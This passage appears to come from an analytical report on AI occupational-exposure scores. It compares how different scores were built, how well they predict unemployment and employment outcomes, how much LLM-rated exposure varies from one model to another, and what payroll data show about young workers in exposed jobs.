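McKinsey's estimate depends heavily on its assumption that automation hardware would become 16% cheaper every year. At that rate, a machine that cost $60,000 in 2016 would cost about $5,200 in 2030. If prices fall more slowly, machines will take longer to become cheaper than the workers they could replace, even if McKinsey was right about every task the machines can do.

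## Machine-learning scores tested against unemployment claims

Webb's patent scores were one of several measures of occupations' exposure to machine learning developed before 2023. Researchers mostly tested these measures against employment and pay. Unemployment was harder to study because few statistics showed unemployed people's previous occupations by state and month.

Frank, Ahn and Moro (2025), in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, used records of unemployment benefits to fill that gap and tested twelve scores. They concluded that individual scores predict unemployment poorly and that a combination of them predicts it well. The first conclusion is better supported.

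Two of the scores they tested, by Brynjolfsson and colleagues and by Felten and colleagues, show how differently researchers can rate the same jobs.

### Suitability for machine learning

Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018), in *What Can Machines Learn, and What Does It Mean for Occupations*, scored work activities instead of whole jobs. O\*NET links the tasks of 964 occupations to 2,069 work activities, many of them shared by several occupations. Crowd workers rated each activity against 23 statements about what makes machine learning feasible, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). An activity is more suitable if, for example, a firm can measure the activity's inputs and results well enough for a machine to learn how one leads to the other. Heavy physical work makes an activity less suitable. An occupation's score for machine-learning suitability is an average of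 its activities' scores.

Averaging task scores leaves little difference between occupations. Scores for individual tasks vary about three times as much as scores for occupations. Occupation scores run from 2.78 for massage therapists to 3.90 for concierges and mechanical drafters, but the middle half lie between 3.40 and 3.50. An error of a tenth of a point could therefore move an occupation from the bottom quarter of the ranking to the top quarter.

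Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that most occupations include some tasks suitable for machine learning, but that few, if any, consist only of such tasks. They therefore expected firms to redesign jobs more often than eliminate them, and did not forecast job losses.

### AI Occupational Exposure

Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021), in *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence*, started from ten applications in which AI had made measurable progress, including image recognition, translation and strategy games such as chess. Crowd workers then rated, from 0 to 1, how closely each application relates to each of the 52 abilities in O\*NET. The sum of an ability's ten ratings is its exposure, A.

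O\*NET also rates how important an ability is in each occupation (I) and what level of it the work requires (L). AI Occupational Exposure is the average exposure of an occupation's abilities, weighted by both ratings:

exposure = sum of (A × L × I) / sum of (L × I)

Suppose written comprehension has an exposure of 6 and manual dexterity an exposure of 2. A records clerk relies on comprehension with a weight of 0.8 and on dexterity with a weight of 0.2, while a surgeon relies on both with a weight of 0.8.

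| | Sum of weighted exposure | Sum of weights | Exposure score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records clerk | 6 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.2 = 5.2 | 1.0 | 5.2 |
| Surgeon | 6 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.8 = 6.4 | 1.6 | 4.0 |

Without the division, the surgeon would look more exposed only because surgery requires more abilities. In the real data, surgeons had the third-highest sum of any occupation but ranked 387th out of 774 after the division. Physicists, who rely mostly on cognitive abilities, had the fourth-highest sum and ranked 61st after it.

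Felten and colleagues state explicitly that their score does not indicate whether AI would replace people in an occupation or help them. Frank and colleagues tested an earlier version from 2018, which reflects the progress of each AI application between 2010 and 2015. That version lacks the division used in the later score, so it tends to rate broad occupations as more exposed.

### The same occupations, rated differently

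Credit authorisers rank near the top on both scores, and plasterers near the bottom. Elsewhere the rankings look quite different.

| | Suitability for machine learning | AI Occupational Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Three highest | Concierges, mechanical drafters, undertakers | Genetic counsellors, financial examiners, actuaries |
| Three lowest | Massage therapists, animal scientists, archaeologists | Dancers, fitness trainers, painters' and plasterers' helpers |

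Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2022) compared the scores across broad groups in *Artificial intelligence and jobs*, a study of online job adverts, using the earlier version of Felten and colleagues' score. The regional study in the previous section has the same main title.

| Group | Suitability for machine learning | Felten and colleagues' score |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals | Low | High |
| Office and administrative staff | High | High |
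| Personal services | Above average | Very low |
| Most production and construction workers | Low | Very low |

The gap for professionals probably comes from the questions the raters answered. Crowd workers linked cognitive abilities closely to AI, and professionals use many of these abilities. But the results of professional work are often hard to measure, which makes the work less suitable for machine learning.

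The choice of score also affected whether the job-advert study found signs that AI was reducing hiring. The study followed US workplaces from 2010 to 2018 and rated each one by the occupations it was hiring for at the start. A workplace one standard deviation more exposed than another on Felten and colleagues' score ended up posting about 14% fewer adverts for jobs outside AI. With suitability for machine learning, the estimate was about 7% *more* adverts, and it was indistinguishable from zero among workplaces in the same industry.

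Acemoglu and his co-authors put more weight on Felten and colleagues' score because workplaces that scored high on it later hired more AI specialists. They suggest that the score for suitability for machine learning reflects tasks that AI could not yet do but could do in the future. They found no detectable effect on total employment or wages in exposed occupations.

### Unemployment risk

The offices that pay unemployment benefits in each US state record the last occupation of every recipient. Frank and colleagues collected these records for every month from 2010 to 2020 and combined them with BLS employment figures. They define the unemployment risk of an occupation, in a given state and month, as:

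unemployment risk = benefit recipients / (benefit recipients + employed workers)

If a state has 98,000 employed sales workers and 2,000 former sales workers on unemployment benefits, their unemployment risk is 2%. Dividing by the size of the workforce changes how states compare. In January 2018, Texas had more construction workers claiming benefits than any other state, but their risk was close to the average across states, according to the University of Pittsburgh's *Unemployment Risk by Occupation, Place, and Time*.

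Employment can rise in an occupation while people in it lose their jobs. Suppose employers in the example dismiss 2,000 sales workers, who go on benefits, and hire 10,000 new ones with different skills. Employment rises by 8%, to 106,000, but unemployment risk rises from 2% to 3.6%. A back-test on employment would count this occupation as a success.

Frank and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.13 between an occupation's share of employment and its unemployment risk. For computer and mathematical occupations in Nebraska, the two rose together, with a correlation of 0.86. Pay was no better an indicator of unemployment risk, since both rose in Vermont's arts and entertainment occupations. Even the overall state unemployment rate had a correlation of just 0.19 with the risk in individual occupations.

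Benefit records leave out school leavers who never got a first job and displaced workers who retire or whose benefits have run out. Because the measure counts everyone on benefits, it can also rise when people take longer to find work, even if dismissals do not increase.

### How well the scores predicted it

Frank and colleagues took the twelve scores from eight sources. Besides the two described above, they included Frey and Osborne's probabilities, the alternative by Arntz and colleagues, Webb's three patent scores and the 2023 language-model score. The others were O\*NET's own rating of how automated a job is and three measures of computer use and routine work by Acemoglu and Autor.

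These scores are only weakly related. For the median pair, one score accounts for 6.8% of the variation in the other, a correlation of about 0.26. The closest pair, at 49%, is Webb's AI and software scores, which share a method. Some disagreement is reasonable, since a score for robots should not match a score for language models. But a policymaker looking for the jobs exposed to AI would get very different lists from different researchers.

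No single score explained much of the variation in unemployment risk across occupations, states and months. Arntz and colleagues' score explained the most, at 10.7%, while Frey and Osborne's explained 0.1%. A preprint of the same study (Frank, Ahn and Moro, 2023) reported the same two figures.

Frank and colleagues then combined the scores using LASSO, a form of regression that can drop unhelpful scores by setting their weights to zero. Together the scores explained 29.8% of the variation. A baseline of simpler predictors, made up of each occupation's skill requirements and share of graduates plus the state, year and month, explained 57.4%. Adding the scores to the baseline raised this to 75.5%, a gain of 18.1 percentage points, compared with 18.3 in the preprint.

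The preprint also shows what each score adds to the baseline separately:

| Score | Explained alone | Added to the baseline | With the baseline, a higher score goes with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arntz and colleagues | 10.7% | 0.8 points | More unemployment |
| Webb (three scores) | 8.9% | 7.8 points | More unemployment (AI and robots) |
| Felten and colleagues | 1.2% | 1.4 points | Less unemployment |
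| Suitability for machine learning | 0.7% | 0.7 points | Less unemployment |
| Frey and Osborne | 0.1% | 11.1 points | Less unemployment |
| All scores | 29.1% | 18.3 points | Varies by score |

Frey and Osborne's score predicts almost nothing on its own, but it adds more to the baseline than any other score in the table. Among occupations with similar skills and education, however, those that Frey and Osborne thought more automatable had lower unemployment risk, not higher. The published combination also gives negative weights to their score, suitability for machine learning, and the language-model score. So the 18-point gain does not mean that more exposed workers were more likely to lose their jobs.

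### What the combination may be fitting

Frank and colleagues interpret the gain as evidence that technology contributes to unemployment. A simpler explanation is that a regression with enough variables can reproduce lasting differences between occupations, whether or not the variables are related to the cause of those differences. For example, construction workers receive unemployment benefits more often than nurses in almost any year, because building work is seasonal and ends when a project does.

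Suppose the average unemployment risk is 4% for builders, 2% for clerks and 1% for nurses. This formula fits all three exactly:

risk = 2 × letters in the occupation's name − vowels − 9

"Builders" has eight letters and three vowels, so the formula gives 16 − 3 − 9 = 4. The formula would also predict well next year if builders, clerks and nurses kept roughly the same risks. It fails for cooks, an occupation it was not fitted to, giving them a risk of −1%.

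The unemployment data have 140,274 observations but only about 22 broad occupational groups, such as sales or construction, so they are closer to this example than their size suggests. A regression needs a constant and 21 variables to fit the averages of 22 groups exactly. The baseline already has 11 variables that describe occupations (ten for skills and one for graduates), and the twelve scores bring the total to 23. In an ordinary regression, twelve columns of random numbers would fit the averages about as well as the scores. LASSO dropped four of the scores, including Felten and colleagues', but the remaining variables could still come close to fitting every group.

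The scores also stay the same throughout the decade, so they cannot explain why a group's unemployment risk rose or fell, except through small shifts in its mix of jobs. Almost everything the scores add must therefore come from lasting differences between groups. A baseline with a separate constant for each group would have left the scores almost nothing to explain, but neither version of the study reports one for unemployment risk.

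The unemployment data end in 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released, so they cannot reflect any effect of chatbots. The language-model score still has a small but statistically significant weight in the combination. It must therefore be related to some other feature of the occupations, and the same may be true of the older scores.

Some of the lasting differences could still be due to technology. If machines kept displacing workers from the same groups throughout the 2010s, those groups would have had higher unemployment for the whole decade. But this method cannot distinguish this displacement from the effects of seasonal work or high turnover.

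### What the cross-validation can rule out

Frank and colleagues also tested the combination with tenfold cross-validation, which divides the observations into ten parts and predicts each part using a model fitted to the other nine. The scores improved these predictions by a similar amount.

How much this shows depends on how the researchers divided the data. If they split the observations at random, the model could have been trained on Ohio's sales workers in March and May 2015 and then tested on the same group in April. The letter-counting formula would pass that test too. A test on an occupation group left out of training entirely would be much harder to pass, as the cooks show. A test on later years would be closer to a real forecast, although a model could still do well by repeating each group's past risk. Neither the published article nor the preprint's supplement mentions holding out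 whole groups or years.

A stricter test would use only scores that existed by 2015, fit the weights on data up to that year, and then predict which groups' unemployment risk *changed* most in the following years. Frank and colleagues acknowledge that they used every score for the whole decade, regardless of when it came out.

They also found that the scores' performance varied by place and time. Webb's three scores predicted unemployment best in California. The association between computer use and higher unemployment risk strengthened until 2016 and then weakened. In 2020, computer use was associated with lower risk, perhaps because people who used computers could work from home during the pandemic. A forecaster would need to know in advance which score would work in a given place and time.

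Frank and colleagues say that their study does not establish cause and effect, that they could not control for every other influence, and that they would have preferred more detailed occupational categories. These caveats fit the evidence better than their statement elsewhere in the article that automation shapes US unemployment.

### Job separations

Frank and colleagues also looked at job separations, which include those of workers who never claim benefits. Their separation figures cover whole states, not occupations, so they gave each state an exposure score by averaging its occupations' scores, weighted by employment.

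Adding all the scores increased the share of variation explained in states' separation rates by 18.8% and in their unemployment rates by 16.8%. These are relative increases, unlike the 18-point gain for occupations. In the preprint's regression for separations, for example, the explained share rose from 37.9% to 45.7%, or about 8 percentage points.

This is weak evidence of displacement. Separations include people who quit for better jobs, which happens more often when the economy is strong. The regressions cover only 50 states and do not control for lasting differences between them. The weights are also unstable. Higher suitability for machine learning is associated with more separations when it is the only score in the preprint's regression, but with far fewer when all the scores are included.

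### Changes in skill requirements

The results for skills are more convincing, because they cover hundreds of detailed occupations instead of 22 groups. O\*NET rates the importance of well over a hundred skills, abilities and activities in each occupation and updates each occupation roughly every five years. Frank and colleagues compared the ratings from 2010 with an update between 2011 and 2017. For each skill they took the lower and the higher of the two ratings, and then calculated:

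skill change = 1 − (sum of lower ratings / sum of higher ratings)

Suppose a job has two skills, and the importance of one falls from 0.8 to 0.6 while the other rises from 0.4 to 0.6. The lower of each skill's two ratings add up to 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0, and the higher add up to 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4, so the skill change is 1 − 1.0/1.4, or about 0.29. An occupation whose ratings stayed the same would get 0.

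The combined scores improved predictions of skill change by 61.1%, again in relative terms. In the preprint, which used 479 occupations, adding them raised the share of variation explained from 25.1% to 35.7%. That regression did include a constant for each broad occupational group, so the improvement came from differences between occupations within the same group. This partly supports the idea that exposure scores should predict changes in tasks better than job losses.

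Occupations with higher suitability for machine learning changed more than others, but those with higher exposure on Felten and colleagues' score changed less. Either score could be useful to a forecaster who already knew whether higher scores went with more or less change, but the word "exposure" suggests the same direction for both.

The measure of skill change is also noisy. Many of O\*NET's ratings come from surveys of workers, so two surveys of an unchanged job would still differ somewhat. Both scores came out in 2018, after the changes they were used to predict, so nobody could have made these predictions in 2010.

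## How the 2023 language-model score was built and how stable it is

One of the twelve scores that Frank and colleagues tested has since become the standard reference for research on chatbots and jobs. It comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), which rated O\*NET tasks by whether a language model could at least halve the time they take. Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning and Pamela Mishkin, who worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, wrote the paper with Daniel Rock of the University of Pennsylvania.

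### The test and the categories

A time saving counts only if quality stays the same, meaning that whoever receives the work would not notice or care that a language model had helped. Raters imagined a worker of average skill with a laptop and OpenAI's most powerful language model. They were to assume that the model could handle 2,000 words of text at a time and knew nothing from the past year unless the user supplied it. They then put each task into a category:

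| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No exposure (E0) | A language model would not halve the time, or would lower the quality | Repairing faulty products |
| Direct exposure (E1) | A chatbot alone could halve the time | Translating a text |
| Exposure through added software (E2) | Software built on a language model could halve the time | Searching a company's own documents |

Raters used a separate label for tasks that need a system to read or create images. Eloundou and colleagues merged this label with E2 in their analysis. They call the 50% threshold somewhat arbitrary and set it high because they expected real time savings to be smaller than the raters' estimates.

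The E2 category is much looser than E1 because the software need not exist, and a rater only has to find it "easy to imagine". One worked example in the instructions puts negotiating contracts in E2 because each side could write down its point of view and a language model could settle the dispute, although, according to the same example, many people would have to agree to work this way.

### Scoring the permit clerk

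Eloundou and colleagues calculated three versions of the score. α counts only directly exposed tasks, while ζ also counts E2 tasks in full. Their preferred version, β, gives E2 tasks half credit because someone still has to invest in the software. Tasks that O\*NET lists as core to an occupation count twice as much as supplemental ones.

Here is the permit clerk from the first section, assuming that answering emails is the only supplemental task:

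| Task | Weight | Category | α | β | ζ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter applications in the register | 2 | E2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Draft standard letters | 2 | E1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Answer routine questions by email | 1 | E2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Inspect building sites | 2 | E0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Settle disputes with applicants | 2 | E2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 9 | | 2 | 4.5 | 7 |
| Score | | | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.78 |

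Settling disputes gets an E2 here by analogy with negotiating contracts. But the instructions also call for E0 on tasks that require a lot of human interaction. Either rating is defensible, and choosing E0 would lower β to 0.39 and ζ to 0.56.

### Human raters and GPT-4

Eloundou and colleagues collected one set of ratings from people and another from an early version of GPT-4. The people were the researchers and contractors experienced in reviewing the output of OpenAI's models. They mostly rated O\*NET's 2,087 general work activities, usually without knowing which occupation an activity belonged to, though the same activity can involve different work in different occupations. "Execute sales or other financial transactions", for example, applies both to casino cashiers, who handle cash in person, and to online merchants. GPT-4 rated the 19,265 tasks one by one and was given the occupation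 each belonged to.

People and GPT-4 agreed on whether a task was directly exposed 81% of the time, but they would have agreed about 75% of the time by chance, because both put only about 15% of tasks in that category. They agreed better on whether language models could ever speed up a task than on whether a chatbot could already do so. The correlation between their ratings was 0.22 for α, compared with 0.59 for β and 0.65 for ζ.

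The ratings matched more closely when averaged over whole occupations, because averaging cancels out some of the errors. Even then, slightly rewording GPT-4's instructions lowered the average occupation's β from 0.33 to 0.26.

### The headline results and the warnings

About 15% of tasks were directly exposed. Including tasks exposed only with added software raised the share to 47% in the human ratings and 56% in GPT-4's. The most quoted results, which use β, are that about 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed.

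The 19% depends heavily on the half credit for E2. Based on the human ratings, the share of workers with more than half of their tasks exposed was 3% without added software and up to 49% with it.

Survey researchers, writers and interpreters had the highest β in the human ratings, all above 0.80. Dishwashers and stonemasons were among 34 occupations with no exposed tasks. Unlike Frey and Osborne's probabilities, exposure tended to rise with pay. The average human-rated β was 0.06 for occupations that need little or no preparation and 0.47 for those that usually require a bachelor's degree.

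Eloundou and colleagues warned that the score does not distinguish between automation and augmentation, and that they were not predicting how fast firms would adopt language models. They noted that their raters knew the models well but not most of the jobs, and that the results might not hold outside the United States. They also advised against treating either the human or the GPT-4 ratings as the truth. Lund and colleagues point out that people who reuse the scores often leave out these limits.

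### The same instructions, given to newer models

If GPT-4's ratings are sound, other capable models given the same instructions should produce similar ones. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) tested this with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*. Mean exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51 depending on the model, and agreement on task labels was as low as 57%.

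The differences are even larger for the share of occupations rated highly exposed. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* reports that one model put this share at 3% and another at 51%. According to the Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?*, GPT-4 rated economists as 10% exposed, GPT-5 just over 50%, and Claude 80%.

Progress in AI could explain some of the difference between GPT-4's ratings and those of later models, if the later ratings reflect what newer systems can do. But it is unlikely to explain why Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed and Gemini 2.5 rated them much lower, since both models came out in the same year.

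The choice of rater also changed the apparent effect of AI on employment. Yin and colleagues ran the same difference-in-differences analysis with each model's scores. In the comparison of US counties, the estimate ranged from significantly negative to positive but indistinguishable from zero, depending on the model. In the comparison of individuals, the size of the estimate varied 2.4-fold. Yin's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (IZA World of Labor, 2026) describes the county result as a switch from predicted job losses to predicted gains, which is too strong because an estimate indistinguishable from zero is not evidence of gains.

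If the models' errors were random, they would mostly make any real relationship look weaker. Systematic errors are worse. The models gave different ratings to chief executives and advertising managers, for example. If one model rates managers much higher than another does, estimates of AI's effect based on its ratings will partly reflect whatever else happened to managers in those years.

### Nine raters in the United Kingdom

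Yin says the models' rankings of occupations barely correlate. *Nine Raters, One Index*, a British study by Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026), found much closer agreement on rankings, though not on levels. The researchers asked nine models from three companies to rate 44 kinds of task in each of 25 occupational groups, then weighted the ratings by how important British workers said each task was in their own job.

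The nine models ranked jobs by exposure in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.74 to 0.92 between any two rankings. But they differed widely on how many jobs were highly exposed. The share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%, depending on the model.

Henseke and colleagues also measured how much each part of the rating process affects the ranking. A value of 1 in the table would mean that the ranking did not change.

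| What changed | Consistency of the ranking |
|---|---|
| Only the random seed | 0.89 to 0.96 |
| The wording of the instructions | 0.85 |
| The model version, within OpenAI | 0.84 |
| The model version, within Google | 0.75 |
| The company | 0.76 |

Replacing one Google model with another changed the scores as much as switching to another company's model. A researcher who checks a score by running the same model again will therefore miss most of the variation.

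The British study may have found more stable rankings partly because it gave its models different instructions. They could divide their answer among the categories, such as 60% E1 and 40% E2, and the threshold was a time saving of 25% instead of 50%. The threshold probably matters little for the ranking, since raising it to 50% cut the share of jobs above 0.5 from 29% to 4% but left the order of jobs almost the same. Requiring a single category seems to matter more. When Henseke and colleagues gave one of their models the original 2023 instructions, its ratings had a correlation of only 0.57 with its own earlier ones, lower than the correlation between any two of the nine models.

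Henseke and colleagues run every analysis nine times, once with each model's scores, and report the full range rather than picking the best rater. They also combine the nine results into one estimate whose margin of error includes the disagreement between models. For pay, all nine models gave similar negative estimates. For job adverts, after adjusting for remote work, seven models gave significantly positive estimates and two gave slightly negative ones. The combined estimate for adverts was indistinguishable from zero, although someone using a single model could easily have reported a precise increase.

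Averaging the nine ratings also raises the ranking's consistency from 0.75 to 0.96, but it cannot remove an error that all the models share. The models were probably trained on many of the same articles about which jobs AI will affect, so their ratings may reflect an opinion common in those articles.

### Whether the scores just measure cognitive work

A stable ranking can still measure the wrong thing. Rai (2026), in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, argues that two of the most cited scores largely measure cognitive work rather than exposure to AI. The table shows how those two scores and Webb's patent score for AI correlate with other measures across 773 occupations.

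| | Language-model score (GPT-4 ratings) | Felten and colleagues | Webb's AI patents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive ability | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| Manual ability | −0.83 | −0.91 | not given |
| Routine task intensity | −0.30 | −0.33 | not given |
| Language-model score | | 0.86 | −0.03 |

These correlations are not a flaw in themselves, because language models work with text and any accurate score would rank office work above roofing. The criticism does not apply to Webb's score, but that score barely separates cognitive work from other work. It would therefore be a strange measure of exposure to chatbots, and Rai does not claim that it is a valid one.

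The language-model exposure score has a correlation of 0.70 with a simple index of cognitive ability, so the index accounts for about half of the variation in the score. The other half could be information about AI or noise, so it is unclear whether the score adds anything to the index.

The 2023 score seems to reflect more than how much cognitive work an occupation involves. Eloundou and colleagues found that exposure was higher in occupations where writing and programming matter more, and lower where science and critical thinking do, though all four are cognitive skills. Henseke and colleagues' British index, which uses similar categories, also predicts which workers say they use AI, even among workers in the same broad occupational class. About two thirds of that relationship remains after accounting for each worker's use of other digital tools. This support is indirect, because the British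 index is not the 2023 score and the study did not control for cognitive ability itself.

Rai's criticism is more damaging to studies of employment and pay. Highly exposed occupations pay more on average, but Rai finds that the relationship reverses among occupations with similar cognitive content. A study that compares more and less exposed occupations after 2022 therefore largely compares desk jobs with manual jobs. A change in remote work, for example, could be mistaken for an effect of AI, because exposure in the British data has a correlation of 0.82 with how many people in an occupation work mainly from home.

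Controlling for cognitive content is a sensible check, but if language models affect certain jobs because those jobs are cognitive, the control will remove part of the effect the researcher wants to measure. An estimate is more convincing if it persists after the control is added, but its disappearance does not show that AI had no effect.

### How the ratings have aged

The system that raters imagined in 2023 could not search the web, read a long report or operate other software. By late 2026, AI agents could do all three. The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2. These results cannot be converted into exposure scores, because the projects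 are not O\*NET tasks, but ratings that assume a 2023 chatbot no longer describe what AI can do.

In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) rewrote the rating instructions to suit current systems. Their raters imagine an agent that can browse the web and use ordinary office software through the worker's account. The raters also have to break each task into steps and choose the category based on the step that takes most of the time.

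Under these rules, the permit clerk's register and emails would probably move from E2 to E1 if an agent could reach the register through a web browser. Settling disputes would probably fall to E0, since the clerk spends most of that time talking to people. With the same weights as before, α rises from 0.22 to 0.56, β rises from 0.50 to 0.56, and ζ falls from 0.78 to 0.56.

Something similar happened across the whole economy. Mouchel and colleagues had seven openly available models rate 18,796 tasks. GPT-4 had classed 13.5% of tasks as directly exposed, and six of the seven models gave a higher figure. But GPT-4 had put 41% of tasks in the categories that depend on added software or images, and the new models put only 12 to 24% there. As a result, whether the new index counts more exposed workers than the old one depends on how much credit those tasks get:

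| Credit for tasks needing added software or images | Workers in occupations above 0.5, 2023 score | Same, new index |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 million | 13.9 million |
| Half | 36.2 million | 39.0 million |
| Full | 74.1 million | 48.7 million |

Which row is right depends on what the index is for, so no evidence about AI can settle it. An index of what workers could do today should probably give little weight to software that nobody has built. More weight makes sense for a ten-year forecast.

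Mouchel and colleagues also released a version adjusted to fit records of what people use Claude for. In this version, the scores for court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21 and for general paediatricians from 0.48 to 0.05, while the score for paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86. Its ranking of occupations correlates at 0.92 with the 2023 ranking when E2 gets half credit, but at only 0.54 when E2 gets none. The lower correlation may help explain why Yin found so little agreement on rankings, since Yin's IZA article describes the occupations in question as having high *direct* exposure. Direct exposure is also where people and GPT-4 agreed least in 2023.

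The new index is also uncertain. The seven models that rated the tasks received news articles, research abstracts and facts about each workplace along with each task. When Mouchel and colleagues removed this material and the instruction to break tasks into steps, the number of workers the same models placed above 0.5 rose from 39.0 million to 69.0 million. The models are also fairly small and may underestimate what larger systems can do, and no independent group of people has checked the labels.

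### Updating a score without breaking it

A new rating can differ from an old one because the technology improved, the instructions changed or the rater changed. All three changed between the 2023 score and the index by Mouchel and colleagues, so the difference between the two does not measure three years of technological progress.

Changing only the rater can change the scores considerably. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) compared older and newer versions of the same AI models and found that the older ones rated tasks about 0.1 lower. Job rankings also changed, with a correlation between versions of 0.54 for the Llama models and 0.36 for the Nova models. Two current models from different companies agreed more closely, with a correlation of 0.68. For this reason, Yin and colleagues warn against updating the 2023 score by simply giving the old instructions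 to a new model.

Mouchel and colleagues plan regular dated releases, in which the models re-rate a task only if the most relevant documents about it have changed. Keeping the same models would make releases comparable, but the models would fall behind the systems they assess. Using both the old and new models for one release would at least show how much of a change in scores came from the switch.

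The 2023 score is out of date, but it is still important for testing predictions because Eloundou and colleagues fixed their ratings before most of the outcomes that researchers now want to explain. Ratings from a model trained in 2026 may describe the present better, but they would make a poor back-test of the years since 2023, because the model's training data may include reports of which jobs people were using AI for or which had started to shrink.

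### Scores meant to last longer

Some researchers try to keep their scores from going out of date by rating features of tasks that should matter regardless of how good current systems are. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) uses features such as how much training data exists for a task and how much tacit knowledge the task requires. Its score has a correlation of 0.72 with the 2023 score.

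*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) rates how easily developers could train a model on a task by reinforcement learning, in which the model practises and receives a reward for good results. Tasks score highly if, for example, a computer can simulate the setting and check the result. Any task that requires a body scores zero. Data entry keyers, proofreaders and payroll clerks rank highest. Chief executives rank much lower than on the 2023 score. Power plant operators rank much higher, because the operators' work involves little text but has outcomes that a computer can check.

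Three models gave almost the same ranking of occupations on this index, with correlations of about 0.97, and their average scores were 29, 29 and 33 out of 100. Some of this agreement is easy to achieve because 44% of tasks score zero for being physical, and the models' ratings rarely differ on which tasks are physical. But the correlations for individual tasks were also high, at 0.87 to 0.90. Replacing one vague question with eight narrower ones may have increased the agreement. Agreement between models does not show that the ratings are right, and Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink say that their index does not predict net employment.

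Instead of asking for ratings, researchers can have AI systems do the work and let people who know the job judge it. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did this for more than 3,000 text-based tasks derived from O\*NET, collecting over 17,000 evaluations from workers in the relevant jobs. They found little evidence that AI suddenly becomes good at small groups of tasks while not improving at others. If progress is that broad, the 2023 ranking should go out of date more slowly than the 2023 levels. Tests like these avoid asking a model to judge its own abilities, but they leave out physical work, and researchers have to repeat them for every new generation of models.

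## Language-model exposure and jobs for young workers

Employers can hire fewer people without dismissing anyone, so a new technology may affect young people looking for a first job before it affects older workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used US payroll records to look for this effect after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. It found that young people's employment in occupations with high language-model exposure scores had fallen well behind their employment in other occupations. Economists disagree about whether AI caused the gap, partly because many of the highly exposed occupations had also moved to remote work.

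### The payroll study

The payroll company ADP serves firms that employ more than 26 million US workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied a sample of firms that appeared in ADP's records every month from January 2021 to June 2026. The sample included between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. They sorted occupations into quintiles using GPT-4's ratings for β, the version of the 2023 score that gives half credit to tasks requiring added software.

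Across all ages, they found no sign of widespread job loss. Employment grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed quintile. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, it fell by about 11% in the two most exposed quintiles and grew by about 10% in the other three. If each group had started with 100 young workers, the exposed group would have ended with 89 and the less exposed group with 110:

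89 / 110 ≈ 0.81

Employment of young people in exposed occupations was therefore 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace.

Nearly half of the 19% gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so it does not mean that AI has eliminated 19% of young people's jobs. Some of that growth may consist of young people who could not find an exposed job and took a less exposed one, which would widen the gap by lowering employment in the exposed occupations and raising it in the less exposed ones. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by only 1.9%.

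Older workers in exposed occupations did not fall behind in this way. In a regression comparing the most and least exposed quintiles, the gap was 17.9 percentage points for workers aged 22 to 25. It was 4.8 points for those aged 26 to 30, which could be due to chance, and close to zero for every older group.

Even for young workers, the score separated the two most exposed quintiles from the other three better than it ranked occupations within those groups. Compared with the least exposed quintile, employment growth was 4 points higher in the second quintile, 1 point lower in the third, 15 points lower in the fourth and 18 points lower in the fifth.

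The ratings predate most of this divergence, but they contain no information about age, so a forecaster could not have used them to predict that only young workers would fall behind. Five other scores, including suitability for machine learning and AI Occupational Exposure, give a similar result, with employment of young workers in the most exposed quintile falling by 10 to 13%. The finding therefore does not depend on one set of ratings, although several of these scores may share the same bias towards office work.

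### Hiring and pay

The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people into exposed occupations. Hiring and separations have both slowed since 2022, at every age and level of exposure. Layoffs do not seem to explain the gap, because young workers' separation rate fell at least as much in the most exposed quintile as in the least exposed one. Routine jobs in the United States and factory jobs in Germany had also shrunk mainly because fewer people entered them.

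A general slowdown in hiring could produce part of this pattern without AI. Exposed jobs are more likely to require a degree, so more people enter them at 22 or later, and the number of young workers in them depends more on recent hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that a similar divergence appears in jobs that do not require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21. They also found that firms had cut hiring of young workers in exposed jobs by more than this difference in entry age would explain.

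Base pay showed no comparable gap. Because hiring fewer beginners raises average pay by itself, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also looked separately at workers who stayed with the same employer and at new recruits. Pay for those who stayed grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs, but this was not specific to young workers. Starting pay for young recruits was not clearly related to exposure.

The data leave out bonuses, commissions, overtime and company shares, which matter most in highly exposed, well-paid occupations. Wages may also adjust slowly, so stable base pay in the first three and a half years is weak evidence about later pay.

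### From 13% to 19%

Earlier versions of the study reported a gap of 13% and then 16%. These figures came from regressions that compared groups of workers within the same firm. If a firm stopped hiring because its sales had fallen, every group of its workers would be affected, so the regressions would not count this as an effect of exposure. The 19% figure is not adjusted for firm-wide changes like this.

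| Data up to | Headline estimate | Adjusted for firm-level shocks? | Gap by the current definition |
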